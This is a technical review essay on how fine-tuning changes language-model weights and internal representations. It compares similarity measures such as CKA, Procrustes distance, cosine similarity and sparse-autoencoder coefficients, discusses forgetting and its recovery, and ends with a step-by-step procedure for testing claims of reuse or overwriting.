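Similar limits apply to continuous symmetries. Multiplying the incoming weights of every unit in a layer by 1.006 changes those parameters by 0.6% and increases the activations of ReLU units by only 0.6%. With the same relative parameter change, a rotation that turns every direction of the residual stream equally could turn them by only about a third of a degree. A rotation confined to a few directions could turn those further, which matters if the activations are concentrated in them. Still, symmetries are unlikely to be the main explanation for the much larger activation changes in T-All and its ordinarily fine-tuned counterpart.

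Even if two independently trained networks learned the same function with the same features, their weights would probably look unrelated until someone matched the units. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) describes the stronger hypothesis that networks with low loss lie in one linearly connected region after their units are suitably reordered. If so, symmetry could account for much of the distance between their weights.

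For a base model and its fine-tuned version, symmetry is more likely to account for part of a weight change that has little effect on the function, especially when training used Adam. In attention layers, this can be measured by comparing the changes in $W_Q$ and $W_K$ with the change in their product $W_Q^{\top}W_K$, which the query–key symmetry leaves unchanged. If each matrix changed much more than the product did, some of that change was probably along the symmetry.

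## What similarity scores leave out

A symmetry can change the weights and the activations without changing what the network computes. Conversely, activations can change in a way that affects the rest of the network while the similarity score stays at its maximum. The weights and activations then appear to disagree only because the score doesn't capture the change in activations.

### Changes that each score ignores

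Suppose fine-tuning multiplies a layer's activations by a positive number $c$ and rotates them by an orthogonal matrix $Q$, so that $H' = cHQ$. This also holds after centering, because the column means undergo the same scaling and rotation. The terms in the formula for linear CKA become

$$\|H'^{\top}H\|_F^2 = c^2\,\|Q^{\top}H^{\top}H\|_F^2 = c^2\,\|H^{\top}H\|_F^2, \qquad \|H'^{\top}H'\|_F = c^2\,\|Q^{\top}H^{\top}H\,Q\|_F = c^2\,\|H^{\top}H\|_F.$$

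$Q$ has no effect because rotating a matrix doesn't change its Frobenius norm. $c^2$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so CKA is exactly 1.

In the small network, two weight changes that each had no effect alone raised the first unit's outputs from 1, 2, 3 to 6, 12, 18 when combined. Since $H' = 6H$, centering gives a CKA of 12²/(2 · 72) = 1, so 1 − CKA is zero even though the layer's output grew sixfold.

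Other scores have different blind spots. The table compares the base activations (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0) with four possible replacements:

| New $h_2$ on the three probe inputs | Linear CKA | Normalized Procrustes | Plain Procrustes | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0), (12, 0), (18, 0) | 1 | 0 | 18.7 | 1 |
| (0, 1), (0, 2), (0, 3) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 10), (2, 10), (3, 10) | 1 | 0 | 14.3 | 0.19 |
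| (1, 0), (2, 0), (6, 0) | 0.89 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

CKA and normalized Procrustes distance miss the scaling, the rotation and the constant shift in the first three rows. Cosine similarity misses any change that affects only the length of the vectors, including the one in the last row, which CKA detects.

### Information in a layer and input to the next one

Ignoring rotation and scale is right if the question is which information a layer carries. Researchers often test for information with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, point out that rotating the activations does not change what such a probe can detect. If a probe with weights $a$ works on the old activations, a probe with weights $Q^{\top}a$ makes identical predictions from the rotated activations.

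Unlike a newly trained probe, the next layer applies its old weights to the new activations unless those weights changed to match. Suppose a unit in the next layer computes ReLU($h$ − 5), where $h$ is the first unit's output. On the base activations of 1, 2 and 3, it outputs 0, 0 and 0. After the sixfold increase, it outputs 1, 7 and 13. In a transformer, normalization would remove a uniform scaling of the residual stream before the next block processes it, but would not undo a rotation.

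In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) propose that a similarity measure should ignore only transformations that leave the model's output probabilities unchanged. They study models in which the probability of a token or label $y$ is proportional to $\exp(f(x)^{\top}g(y))$, where $f(x)$ is the final representation and $g(y)$ is an output vector for $y$. If two such models give the same probabilities on every input, and the vectors span the space, then their final representations differ only by an invertible linear map and their output vectors differ by a matching map.

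CKA doesn't meet this standard. It falls after a stretch that the output vectors fully compensate for, and it stays the same after a rotation that they don't compensate for. If fine-tuning leaves the output vectors unchanged and they span the space, every rotation that moves the final representation changes the output probabilities. Scaling the representation can change them too. With only two tokens, whose scores are 1 and 0, the first has a probability of 73%, and multiplying $f(x)$ by six raises it to 99.8%.

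Nearly equal outputs do not guarantee similar representations either. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models with dissimilar representations, then lengthen the models' output vectors while keeping the representations fixed. As the vectors grow, both models assign nearly all probability to the same label, so the difference between their output distributions shrinks toward zero.

In *A Step Towards Forgetting*, Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026) found a case where a rotation mattered. They trained the language model OLMo-1B to label numbered objects "red" or "blue", then taught it a second set of labels. One update in the second stage raised the loss on the first set from 0.086 to 0.376 and cut accuracy from 100% to 50%. They then used 16 of the objects to fit the rotation that best mapped the first layer's final-token activations after the update onto those before it.

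They then applied this rotation to the updated model's activations for the other 16 objects and ran the remaining layers. The loss fell to 0.110, which undid 91.6% of the increase, and accuracy returned to 100%. The rotation preserved every distance between activations, so the CKA between the rotated and unrotated activations would be 1. Even comparing vectors point by point would have been misleading, because the rotated activations were slightly further from the pre-update ones on average (a mean squared distance of 0.00624, compared with 0.00603).

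Four random rotations changed the loss by no more than 0.017, so the effect depended on the particular rotation. But Ruscio and colleagues chose this update after examining the training runs. Fitted rotations gave mixed results elsewhere in OLMo and had much smaller effects in Pythia models. Zhou's correction for an overall rotation also made almost no difference. The experiment is good evidence that a rotation can affect behavior, but not that fine-tuning usually causes harmful rotations.

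### When a few directions decide the score

A score can also miss changes that it doesn't ignore by design. Suppose fine-tuning deletes some of a layer's directions and leaves the rest alone. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of the base activations along their $i$-th principal component, one of a set of perpendicular directions ordered by variance. If only the components in a set $K$ survive, then

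$$\mathrm{CKA} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i \in K}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}.$$

Because the variances are squared, strong components count far more than weak ones. Take a layer with one component of variance 100 and 100 components of variance 1, so the strong component accounts for half of the total variance:

| Deleted | Linear CKA | Normalized Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 weak components | 0.995 | 0.77 |
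| The one strong component | 0.10 | 0.77 |

Procrustes distance is the same for the two deletions because each removes half of the variance, but CKA makes one look trivial and the other almost total. A low CKA like those Takagi found could therefore come from a change in only a few strong directions.

Irrelevant noise can lower CKA as well. A derivation in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that when two representations carry the same signal but one has strong noise added across many units, CKA falls to roughly $\sqrt{k/P}$ or less. Here $k$ is the number of directions the signal occupies and $P$ is the number of probe inputs. With 10 directions and 1,000 inputs, this bound is about 0.1.

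Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured the effect of weak directions in BERT, an early text transformer, by deleting principal components from its last layer, weakest first. They then checked how well a linear probe could still classify sentence sentiment. A change counted as detectable once it exceeded the typical difference between networks trained from different random seeds. They also tested PWCCA, a measure based on correlations that don't depend on each direction's variance.

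| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over chance before CKA detected any change. The drawback of PWCCA's sensitivity was that it gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two networks with different seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network.

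Ding and colleagues then tested how well each measure tracked differences in function. They computed rank correlations between the measured distances and the differences in accuracy:

| What varied between the models | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pre-training seed | sentiment probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Deleted components and pre-training seed | sentiment probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
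| Fine-tuning seed | sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | antonym test | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | numerical test | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

Procrustes distance was the most consistent, so it is a sensible default on this evidence. The third row is the most relevant to fine-tuning because all 100 models started from the same pre-trained BERT, but it compares the fine-tuned models with one another, not with their base. None of these scores is very informative about the behaviors in the last two rows. These are small models from before 2021, so the exact correlations may not carry over to current models.

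### Sparse autoencoders and the drop from 0.96 to 0.557

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes a coefficient for every feature, setting most to zero, and its decoder uses these coefficients as the weights in the sum. The network is trained to reconstruct the vector accurately with few nonzero coefficients. Researchers use these features because they are often easier to interpret than single units.

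Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, compared raw activations with autoencoder coefficients in four fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 1B. The starting model was already instruction-tuned. Three versions trained on 2,000 examples each and the fourth, for tool calling, on 50. The autoencoders came from Google's Gemma Scope 2 collection, which had trained them on the model before this fine-tuning. The table gives cosine similarities at the end of training, using a dictionary of 262,144 features:

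| Fine-tuning task | Raw, layer 7 | Raw, layer 22 | Coefficients, layer 7 | Coefficients, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

The paper's introduction gives 0.509 instead of 0.557 for the lowest value. Chopra concludes that the stable raw activations mask substantial changes in meaning.

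The raw scores can make the change look smaller than it is. If two vectors of equal length have a cosine of 0.960, their difference is $\sqrt{2(1 - 0.96)}$ ≈ 28% as long as either one. Cosine similarity also includes any component that all the activations share. If a constant component made up 90% of the squared length and stayed the same, the remaining parts would need a cosine of only 0.6 to give a total of 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.6 = 0.96. That 0.6 is close to the autoencoder score of 0.557, though it involves no autoencoder. Gemma Scope's encoder first subtracts a learned constant vector, which may explain some of the gap between the raw and autoencoder scores. Comparing centered raw activations would show how much.

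The autoencoder may also exaggerate the change. Gemma Scope keeps a feature's score only if it exceeds a threshold, so a tiny shift can switch a feature on or off. Suppose two features have a threshold of 1, and their scores change from (1.05, 0.95) to (0.95, 1.05). The cosine between the old and new scores is 0.995. After thresholding, the coefficients change from (1.05, 0) to (0, 1.05), and their cosine is 0.

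In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) measured such switches in Pythia models by removing one feature at a time and recording the effect on an autoencoder at the next layer. In autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the highest scores, features switching on or off accounted for 73–84% of the squared coefficient change whenever the selection changed. The share was 5% in an autoencoder that keeps all positive scores, where coefficients don't jump. Li also found that decoding the switched features back into activations gave a larger change than the one that occurred in the model. These experiments didn't involve fine-tuning or Gemma's type of autoencoder, but Gemma's thresholds also make coefficients jump.

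A third concern is that the dictionary no longer suits the fine-tuned model. Gupte and colleagues tested this by training models on their own generated text for five rounds and comparing them with models that kept training on real text. The original autoencoders reconstructed the self-trained models' activations increasingly badly. Further training of the autoencoders largely fixed this, so much of the apparent damage came from an outdated dictionary.

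In Pythia-160M, however, probes that used only the best one, two or five features still performed worse, although probes that used all the features recovered. The information remained but had spread over more features. A drop in coefficient similarity can thus reflect a real reorganization that does not show up in reconstruction quality.

Chopra argues that any change in the coefficients must be genuine because the autoencoder stayed fixed. Chopra is right that the activations changed, but this doesn't show by how much. A fairer baseline would change the original activations randomly by the same amount as fine-tuning did and measure how far the coefficients move. Without that baseline, the score of 0.557 is good evidence that fine-tuning changed the activations in ways that affect the autoencoder's coefficients, but it doesn't mean that nearly half of the layer's content changed.

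### Comparing scores between layers

Studies of fine-tuning often find the largest representation change near the output. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (2020), for example, concluded from CKA that fine-tuning affects the top layers of BERT and XLNet most. Researchers have used such results to justify freezing the early layers.

Goerttler and Obermayer (2022), in *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations*, found that early layers also changed less than later ones in a small image network trained from random weights, which had no pre-trained knowledge to keep. A small change in an early layer therefore does not by itself show that fine-tuning reused that layer. In a later paper, *Unveiling the Dynamics of Transfer Learning Representations* (2024), they advise against comparing these similarity scores across layers to judge their importance.

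They propose comparing each layer with the same layer in related training runs, created by randomizing the labels to different degrees. In the 2022 experiments, the early layers of a network pre-trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, changed little when the network was fine-tuned on new images of the same kind. They changed somewhat more with systematically relabeled images or photographs of house numbers, and far more with random labels. The random-label run shows how much an early layer can change, so the smaller scores can be judged against it.

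Comparing CKA scores across layers also requires caution because layers can distribute their variance differently. If one layer has a single dominant direction and another spreads its variance evenly, the same loss of weak directions will produce different CKA scores. The same problem affects Billa's rising depth profiles, although the equal-step runs at least provide a comparison for each layer.

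In extreme cases, the score at one layer has no meaning. In *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning*, Ogawa, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) used CKA between each layer's input and output to choose which layers to train. In RoBERTa, a text model similar to BERT, the first layer had a CKA near zero, as if it transformed its input completely. But they had recorded only the classifier token, a special marker at the start of every text. Before the first layer, this token has the same vector for every text, so subtracting the mean, as CKA does, leaves only zeros.

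The formula then gives 0/0, and the near-zero result reflects how the software handles that case. Ogawa and colleagues excluded the first layer from selection after finding that including it changed average performance by less than 0.2 percentage points. Comparing a base model with a fine-tuned one would run into the same problem if the comparison used this token at the embedding layer.

### Probe inputs and token positions

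The number of probe inputs affects the score even if the networks stay the same. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) notes that CKA has no unbiased estimator. For two unrelated sets of random activations with $p$ units each, spread evenly in all directions, the expected CKA on $n$ probe inputs is roughly

$$\frac{p}{p + n}.$$

With 768 units and 100 inputs, this is 0.88, although the activations have nothing in common. With 10,000 inputs, it is 0.07. Real activations concentrate in fewer directions, so the bias is usually smaller. The bias raises scores, so it cannot explain the low CKA that Takagi measured with 100 samples, but it could make a high score from a small probe set meaningless.

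Mixing different kinds of input can also raise CKA. Suppose half of the probe inputs are English text and half are code, and the layer separates them along one direction with a variance of 100. Within each half, the activations vary along 100 other directions with a variance of 1 each. If fine-tuning replaced the variation within each half with unrelated variation but kept the two halves apart, CKA on a large mixed set would still be about 0.99. On English text alone, or on code alone, it would be close to zero. Computing CKA separately for each kind of input avoids this inflation.

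Similarity scores also depend on where the inputs come from. Chopra's probe inputs were held-out examples from each fine-tuning task, 100 per task except for tool calling, which had 13. They show how the model's response to the new task changed, but not whether its response to other text stayed the same. Probe inputs from the old data can miss changes that appear only on new data, as with the ReLU unit that was inactive on old data but active on new data.

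The choice of token position can matter just as much. *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (2021) used only the classifier token. Ogawa and colleagues used that token for models like BERT and the last token for models that generate text, because the final prediction is read from those positions. Chopra computed a cosine for every token and averaged the cosines.

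Suppose a text has 100 tokens and fine-tuning makes the last token's activation perpendicular to its old value while leaving the others unchanged. Chopra's method would give a similarity of 0.99, and a comparison of the last token alone would give 0. Averaging the activation vectors before comparing them, as Billa does, can hide even more. If one token's activation changes by $v$ and another's by $-v$, the two changes cancel in the average.

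## What can be concluded about reuse and overwriting

"Reuse" and "overwriting" each have at least three meanings, and evidence for one meaning often says little about the others.

### Three senses of reuse and three of overwriting

| Claim | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse: weights kept | The layer's weights are still close to the base model's | parameter change |
| Reuse: representation kept | The layer still produces similar activations on the chosen inputs | representation change |
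| Reuse: causal role kept | What pre-training put in the layer still helps the fine-tuned model do its task | removing or replacing it |
| Overwriting: weights moved | The layer's weights are far from the base model's | parameter change |
| Overwriting: information not decodable | A newly trained probe cannot read the old information from the activations | probes trained on old data |
| Overwriting: ability not recoverable | Brief retraining does not bring back an old ability | retraining on a few old examples |

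A network can lose an output while keeping the information needed to produce it. Suppose fine-tuning shrinks the first row of $W_2$ in the small two-layer network from (1, 0) to (0.1, 0). The first unit's outputs on the three probe inputs fall from 1, 2, 3 to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3. $h_1$ is unchanged, so a probe can still read the inputs from it and retraining only has to correct one weight, even though the outputs alone suggest that the network has forgotten almost everything.

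By contrast, the earlier change of the top-left weight of $W_1$ from 1 to −1 destroys the information itself. It makes $h_1$ equal to (0, 0) on every probe input, so no probe can distinguish them. Retraining on these inputs doesn't help, because every gradient is zero.

A recovery test needs a baseline. If a fine-tuned model regains an ability in 50 steps, it may have kept something from pre-training, or the ability may be easy to learn. Measuring how long a similar model that never had the ability takes to learn it helps distinguish these explanations. Probes also need a baseline, such as the activations of a random network, because a flexible probe can learn much of the task itself. Even if a probe succeeds, the model may not use the information the probe finds.

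### Forgetting that reverses

A model can stop using something it has learned long before it loses it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured when each happens in small transformers. They pre-trained the models on an artificial grammar with several interchangeable rules for expanding each symbol, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half the rules.

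The share of deleted rules in the models' own output soon fell from about 50% to nearly zero. But the models still represented a deleted rule in the prompt almost exactly like its permitted equivalents, and could still use such prompts to predict the next token. The representation and these predictions deteriorated together, but only after orders of magnitude more training.

The two changes also depended differently on the learning rate $\eta$. If every step moves the weights in the same direction, $t$ steps move them by about $\eta t$. If the steps are mostly noise, they partly cancel, and the distance is only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. Moving the weights by a distance $d$ therefore takes about $d/\eta$ steps when they all point the same way, but about $(d/\eta)^2$ steps when they are mostly noise.

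Luo and colleagues found that the output changed at the rate expected from steady drift, and the representation at the rate expected from noise. Halving the learning rate would thus double the time until the model stops using the deleted rules, but quadruple the time until it loses its representation of them. Weight decay hastened this loss, while a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained weights delayed or prevented it. A transformer pre-trained on two languages and fine-tuned on one showed a similar gap between loss of use and loss of representation.

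Old abilities can also return. Zheng and colleagues used the term "spurious forgetting" in 2025 for losses that brief training on a few old examples can undo. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, describe a recovery that didn't require old examples. They pre-trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on new people whose details overlapped with only one of the sets. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then declined slowly and permanently.

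They explain the collapse with a simplified two-layer model in which each fact's input vector has a part common to all facts and a part of its own. While the model learns the new facts, the hidden state $h_a$ of an old fact moves according to

$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} \approx -\alpha\,\bar\delta,$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the common part and $\bar\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden states, averaged over the new facts. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old hidden states move together. This shift favors the new answers over the old ones but barely changes how the old facts differ from each other. Once the model has learned the new facts, the normalization layer causes training to reverse the shift. The slow decline comes from smaller changes specific to each fact, which accumulate.

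CKA would not detect the shared shift in the hidden states before normalization, because it subtracts the mean activation. The size of the weight update would not reveal the shift either. In the simplified model, removing only the part of the first layer's update that acts on the common direction restored recall almost entirely. In a pre-trained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update also restored recall of old facts.

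### The four combinations

The table lists the conclusions about reuse and overwriting that each combination of the two measures can support. "Small" and "large" are relative to a baseline, such as other fine-tuning runs from the same base model.

| Parameter change | Representation change | Possible causes | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | little change of either kind; changes that cancel; a score or probe set that misses the change | The layer responds to these inputs much as before, in the respects that the score covers | whether the new task uses the layer; how it responds to other inputs |
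| Small | Large | inherited change; a small update aligned with the inputs; change in a few directions that dominate the score | The activations differ although the weights are close to the base model's | whether the new weights or the new inputs caused the difference; whether information was lost |
| Large | Small | inactive units; unused input directions; a poorly aligned update; duplicate units; a score that ignores the change | The layer's response to these inputs largely survived the weight change | the response to other inputs, especially new ones if the probe inputs are old |
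| Large | Large | new features; own and inherited change together; symmetries that the next layer undoes | Both the weights and the activations differ | whether the network's function changed; whether old abilities are lost or recoverable |

None of these combinations of parameter change and representation change establishes a layer's causal role. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on image tasks with at most ten training images per class in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*. Full fine-tuning moved each block's weights by an l2 distance of 0.01–0.07, while LoRA moved them by 0.4–1.0. Yet full fine-tuning changed the representation more in the deep layers, according to CKA. An analyst who looked only at weights would therefore disagree with one who looked only at deep activations about which method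 had changed the model more. Average accuracies over 6,000 tasks were close, at 76.8% for full fine-tuning and 77.7% for LoRA.

### "The weights hardly moved, so the model reuses pre-trained knowledge"

This argument needs three premises:

1. The layer's fine-tuned weights are close to its base weights.
2. A layer with nearly the same weights still performs nearly the same computation.
3. The fine-tuned model relies on that computation for its task.

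Parameter change measures only how much fine-tuning changed the weights, which doesn't establish that the model reused an existing skill. The best argument for reuse is that a small update seems unlikely to build a complex skill from nothing, so most of the skill must have been in the model before fine-tuning.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, offer some support for this argument. They pre-trained 278 small transformers, which differed only in their random seeds, on geometric facts about cities, then fine-tuned each one to calculate angles between lines connecting cities. The fine-tuning examples never combined cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere, but the test examples did. Models whose weights moved less during fine-tuning tended to do better on the test (r = −0.40). This correlation is in the predicted direction,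 but it accounts for only 16% of the variance in test performance.

Premise 2 fails when a small update is well aligned with the inputs, as it may have been in the image models above. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* illustrates how much a small update can matter. The paper infers reuse from medical language models whose weights stayed close to the base model's and whose feed-forward units were active in nearly the same pattern. It then subtracts the weight change that fine-tuning had made:

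| Medical model | Average accuracy | After subtracting the update |
|---|---|---|
| Aloe-Alpha (Llama 3) | 72.4% | 25.3% |
| Aloe-Beta (Qwen2.5) | 80.2% | 74.4% |
| MediPhi (Phi-3.5) | 79.3% | 78.9% |

The Llama model's accuracy on four-option clinical questions fell to 10.3%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it probably stopped answering in the required form. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that the update contained the model's medical knowledge. MediPhi may have lost so little because its starting model was already instruction-tuned. In all three cases, the knowledge could have come mostly from pre-training, with a small update making it usable in the Llama model. The conclusion about reuse may therefore be right, but the closeness of the weights doesn't establish it.

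Takagi's iGPT is a counterexample to premise 3, because its weights barely changed and it still failed the task. To test the premise directly, one can replace the layer's pre-trained weights with random ones of the same size, fine-tune again and see whether the model does worse.

### "The representation changed greatly, so the model does not reuse pre-trained features"

1. The layer's activations on the probe inputs are very different from before.
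2. The pre-trained features are therefore gone.
3. Features that are gone cannot have contributed to the fine-tuned model's performance.

A large change in representation sometimes accompanies a real loss of ability. In the grammar experiments by Luo and colleagues, the models became worse at using deleted rules in prompts as their representation of those rules changed. To interpret large changes, Goerttler and Obermayer compared a fine-tuned image network with both its pre-trained version and its original random initialization. The fine-tuned representation was closer to the randomly initialized one after training on random labels, but closer to the pre-trained one after training on relabeled images of the same kind or on house numbers.

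The paper describes the random-label result as "unlearning" the pre-trained structure. This is a reasonable reading of the similarity scores, but the experiment didn't test whether a probe could still decode the old classes or whether brief retraining could restore them.

Yang and Park give a better causal argument that keeping a good representation matters. They trained two models that generalized poorly to match the layer-5 activations of one that generalized well, and continued this training during fine-tuning. Accuracy on the mixed-city test rose from below 10% to 28% and 27%. Training them to match the good model's outputs instead left accuracy at about 7%.

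They also fine-tuned all 278 models with a penalty on changes to the layer-5 representation. Without the penalty, median accuracy on new examples of the training task was 89%. With it, accuracy ranged from 10% to 86%, and the models that still learned the task were more likely to generalize (r = 0.67). Apparently, some models could learn the task using their existing representation, while others needed to change it. Preserving the representation did not always preserve performance on old tasks, however. In a test of four models, a similar penalty more than halved one model's error on an old distance task but made no difference for the other three.

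Premise 2 is still too strong in general. The BERT studies of 2020 and 2021 found large changes in the upper layers, but Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, also examined the kind of change. They grouped activations by label, for example by part of speech, and measured the distances between the groups. Fine-tuning moved the groups apart but largely preserved their relative positions. According to their summary of the 2020 work, linguistic information also survived fine-tuning. Their own method uses only the labels of the task at hand, so it could miss the loss of information irrelevant to that task.

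The shared shift described by Palit and colleagues is another counterexample to premise 2. The old facts remained stored even though their hidden states had moved so far that the model could no longer retrieve those facts.

Premise 3 can also fail, because pre-trained features may help training and then disappear. Takagi attributed GPT-2's success at robot control to context-like information acquired from language, even though its activations changed in almost every layer. Single GPT-2 blocks sped up learning in a random network, which is evidence that the pre-trained weights helped but doesn't show which pre-trained features remained at the end of training.

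### "The early layers keep their representation, so they can be frozen"

1. The early layers' representations are similar before and after fine-tuning.
2. Training therefore changed nothing important in those layers.
3. The model would do as well if they had been frozen.

Premise 1 would support much of this if it held exactly. If the early activations were identical on every possible task input, combining the base model's early layers with the fine-tuned later layers would give exactly the fine-tuned model's outputs. A good solution with frozen early layers would then exist, although training might not find it. But real activations are only similar, and later layers can amplify small differences.

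Experiments by Zhao and colleagues show that the similarity score does not reliably show which layers to train. In their OLMo2 models, the representation changed mostly near the output, which would suggest training only the layers there. They divided OLMo2-13B into ten equal groups of layers and trained LoRA additions in one group at a time. On ToxiGen, a test involving toxic text, accuracy was 45.0% when they trained the first group, 47.7% for the fifth and 38.2% for the last.

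Training only the middle three fifths of OLMo2-13B's layers gave 30% on school mathematics, compared with 27% for training all of them. Freezing the first fifth was harmless in this case, as the inference implies. But freezing the last fifth was harmless too, although the representation changed most there. The stable middle layers were the most useful to train.

How much early layers change also depends on the new task, as in Goerttler and Obermayer's experiments, so the direct way to test whether the fine-tuned network reuses them is to freeze them and train again.

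### Weight change as the driver of representation change

Zhao and colleagues also link the two measures more strongly than most studies do, calling weight change the "driving force" behind representation change. In OLMo2-13B, weight change rose from about 0.05 in the early layers to over 0.10 in the last one. Across layers, it correlated at −0.79 with the cosine similarity between base and fine-tuned activations.

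This correlation is weak evidence of a causal link. Two quantities that both change steadily with depth will be correlated across layers even if neither causes the other, and inherited change alone can make activations diverge with depth. The weight measure also appears to come from a separate fine-tuning run on a different dataset, while the activations come from published models. Billa's experiments with frozen layers and equal-step runs test the causal claim more directly.

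Zhao and colleagues ran one intervention, exchanging blocks of layers between the base and fine-tuned models. On MMLU, replacing the first or last fifth of OLMo2-13B's layers lowered accuracy by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.3. These differences are too small to show much about where fine-tuning stored anything.

One paper concludes that the top layers overwrite old features while the middle layers integrate new information with old. Its evidence is a comparison of perplexity on a set of instruction prompts after training different layers. Perplexity was 14.54 after training the middle layers, 14.65 after training the last ones and 14.70 after training all of them. These differences are about 1%, and a perplexity score cannot show whether particular knowledge was lost, hidden or recoverable.

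### Layers that change and components that matter

*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* examines whether the layers that change most also matter most. The researchers fine-tuned four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters on six datasets, two each for sentiment classification, question answering and translation.

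They estimated importance with edge attribution patching, which treats the model as a graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads and feed-forward parts, and each edge carries one component's output to a later one. An exact test of an edge would run the model on a normal prompt, replace the edge's value with the one from a corrupted prompt, and measure how much the correct answer's score drops. The corrupted prompt hides the crucial words, such as "tedious" in a negative film review.

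Testing every edge this way would take a very large number of runs, so the method estimates the effects from gradients:

$$S_{u \to v} = \Big|\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\nabla_{a_v}\mathcal{L}(x) \cdot \Delta a_{v,x}\big]\Big|.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the score of the correct answer relative to its closest competitor, and $\Delta a_{v,x}$ is the change in component $v$'s input caused by corrupting component $u$. The gradient estimates how much $\mathcal{L}$ changes per unit of change in that input.

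The estimate assumes that the effect is linear. Suppose the answer's score is ReLU($a$ − 5). If corruption changes $a$ from 6 to 1, the score drops by 1, but the estimated drop is 5 because the gradient at 6 is 1 and $a$ changes by 5. If corruption instead changes $a$ from 4 to 9, the score rises by 4, but the estimate is zero because the gradient at 4 is zero. The formula also averages over inputs before taking the absolute value, so an edge that helps on half of the inputs and hurts equally on the other half gets an estimate of zero.

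The researchers therefore tested the 400 highest-scoring edges in each model by corrupting them directly. This reduced performance by 79–86%, while corrupting 400 random edges reduced it by 44–67%. The method finds edges that matter more than average, but the large effect of corrupting random edges means that many others matter too.

The important components were concentrated in a few layers, and these were mostly not the layers whose attention patterns or representations changed most. The paper calls the relation between change and importance weak, but it bases this on a comparison of layer profiles and reports no correlation coefficient.

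Part of the mismatch may arise because a layer's representation change includes change inherited from earlier layers, while an edge score belongs to particular components. The attribution also covers only the fine-tuned models, so it doesn't show whether the important components already did the same job before fine-tuning. Establishing reuse in the causal sense would require running the same analysis on the base model and comparing the results.

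In the paper, fine-tuning on one task tended to harm performance on another more when the two tasks shared a larger number of important edges. The researchers then froze the shared components and fine-tuned the rest. In all nine combinations of model and tasks, this gave better results on the other task than ordinary fine-tuning, with relative improvements of 2% to 84%. However, freezing any components limits how much a model can change, and the paper reports no control in which the same number of randomly chosen components were frozen. It also doesn't report how well the models learned the new task with the shared components frozen.

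Patching activations between models and restoring weights can give more specific evidence. In the experiments described earlier, patching sometimes transferred most of a new ability to the base model, and Jin and colleagues recovered some science performance by partly restoring selected weights.

### A procedure for an analyst

1. Decide which sense of reuse or overwriting the claim concerns, and name the layer and the ability.
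2. Report the relative parameter change for each weight matrix, using the weights at the precision the model runs in. Also run the layer with only its weights changed, only its input changed, and both changed, to separate its own change from inherited change and their interaction.
3. Report CKA or Procrustes distance together with a direct comparison of the activation vectors, including their lengths and means. Record the same site and token positions in both models.
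4. Do this separately on new-task examples that the model didn't train on, on old-task examples, and on text resembling the pre-training data. Repeat it with more inputs to check that the scores are stable.
5. Compare the results with other runs, such as fine-tuning from random weights, fine-tuning on random labels, or adding a random weight update of the same size.
6. Choose an intervention that matches the claim:

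| Question | Intervention | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the fine-tuned model need this layer's new weights? | Restore the layer's base weights | the fine-tuned layer placed in the base model, since layers can depend on each other |
| Does the layer need to train at all? | Freeze it and fine-tune again | freezing other layers with equally many weights |
| Did the layer's pre-trained weights help? | Replace them with random weights before fine-tuning | the same replacement in other layers |
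| Does the model use a feature in the activations? | Remove the feature, or patch it in from the other model | random changes of the same size |
| Is old information still there? | Train a new probe on old data | probes on the base model and on a random network |
| Can the old ability return? | Retrain briefly on a few old examples | a similar model that never had the ability |

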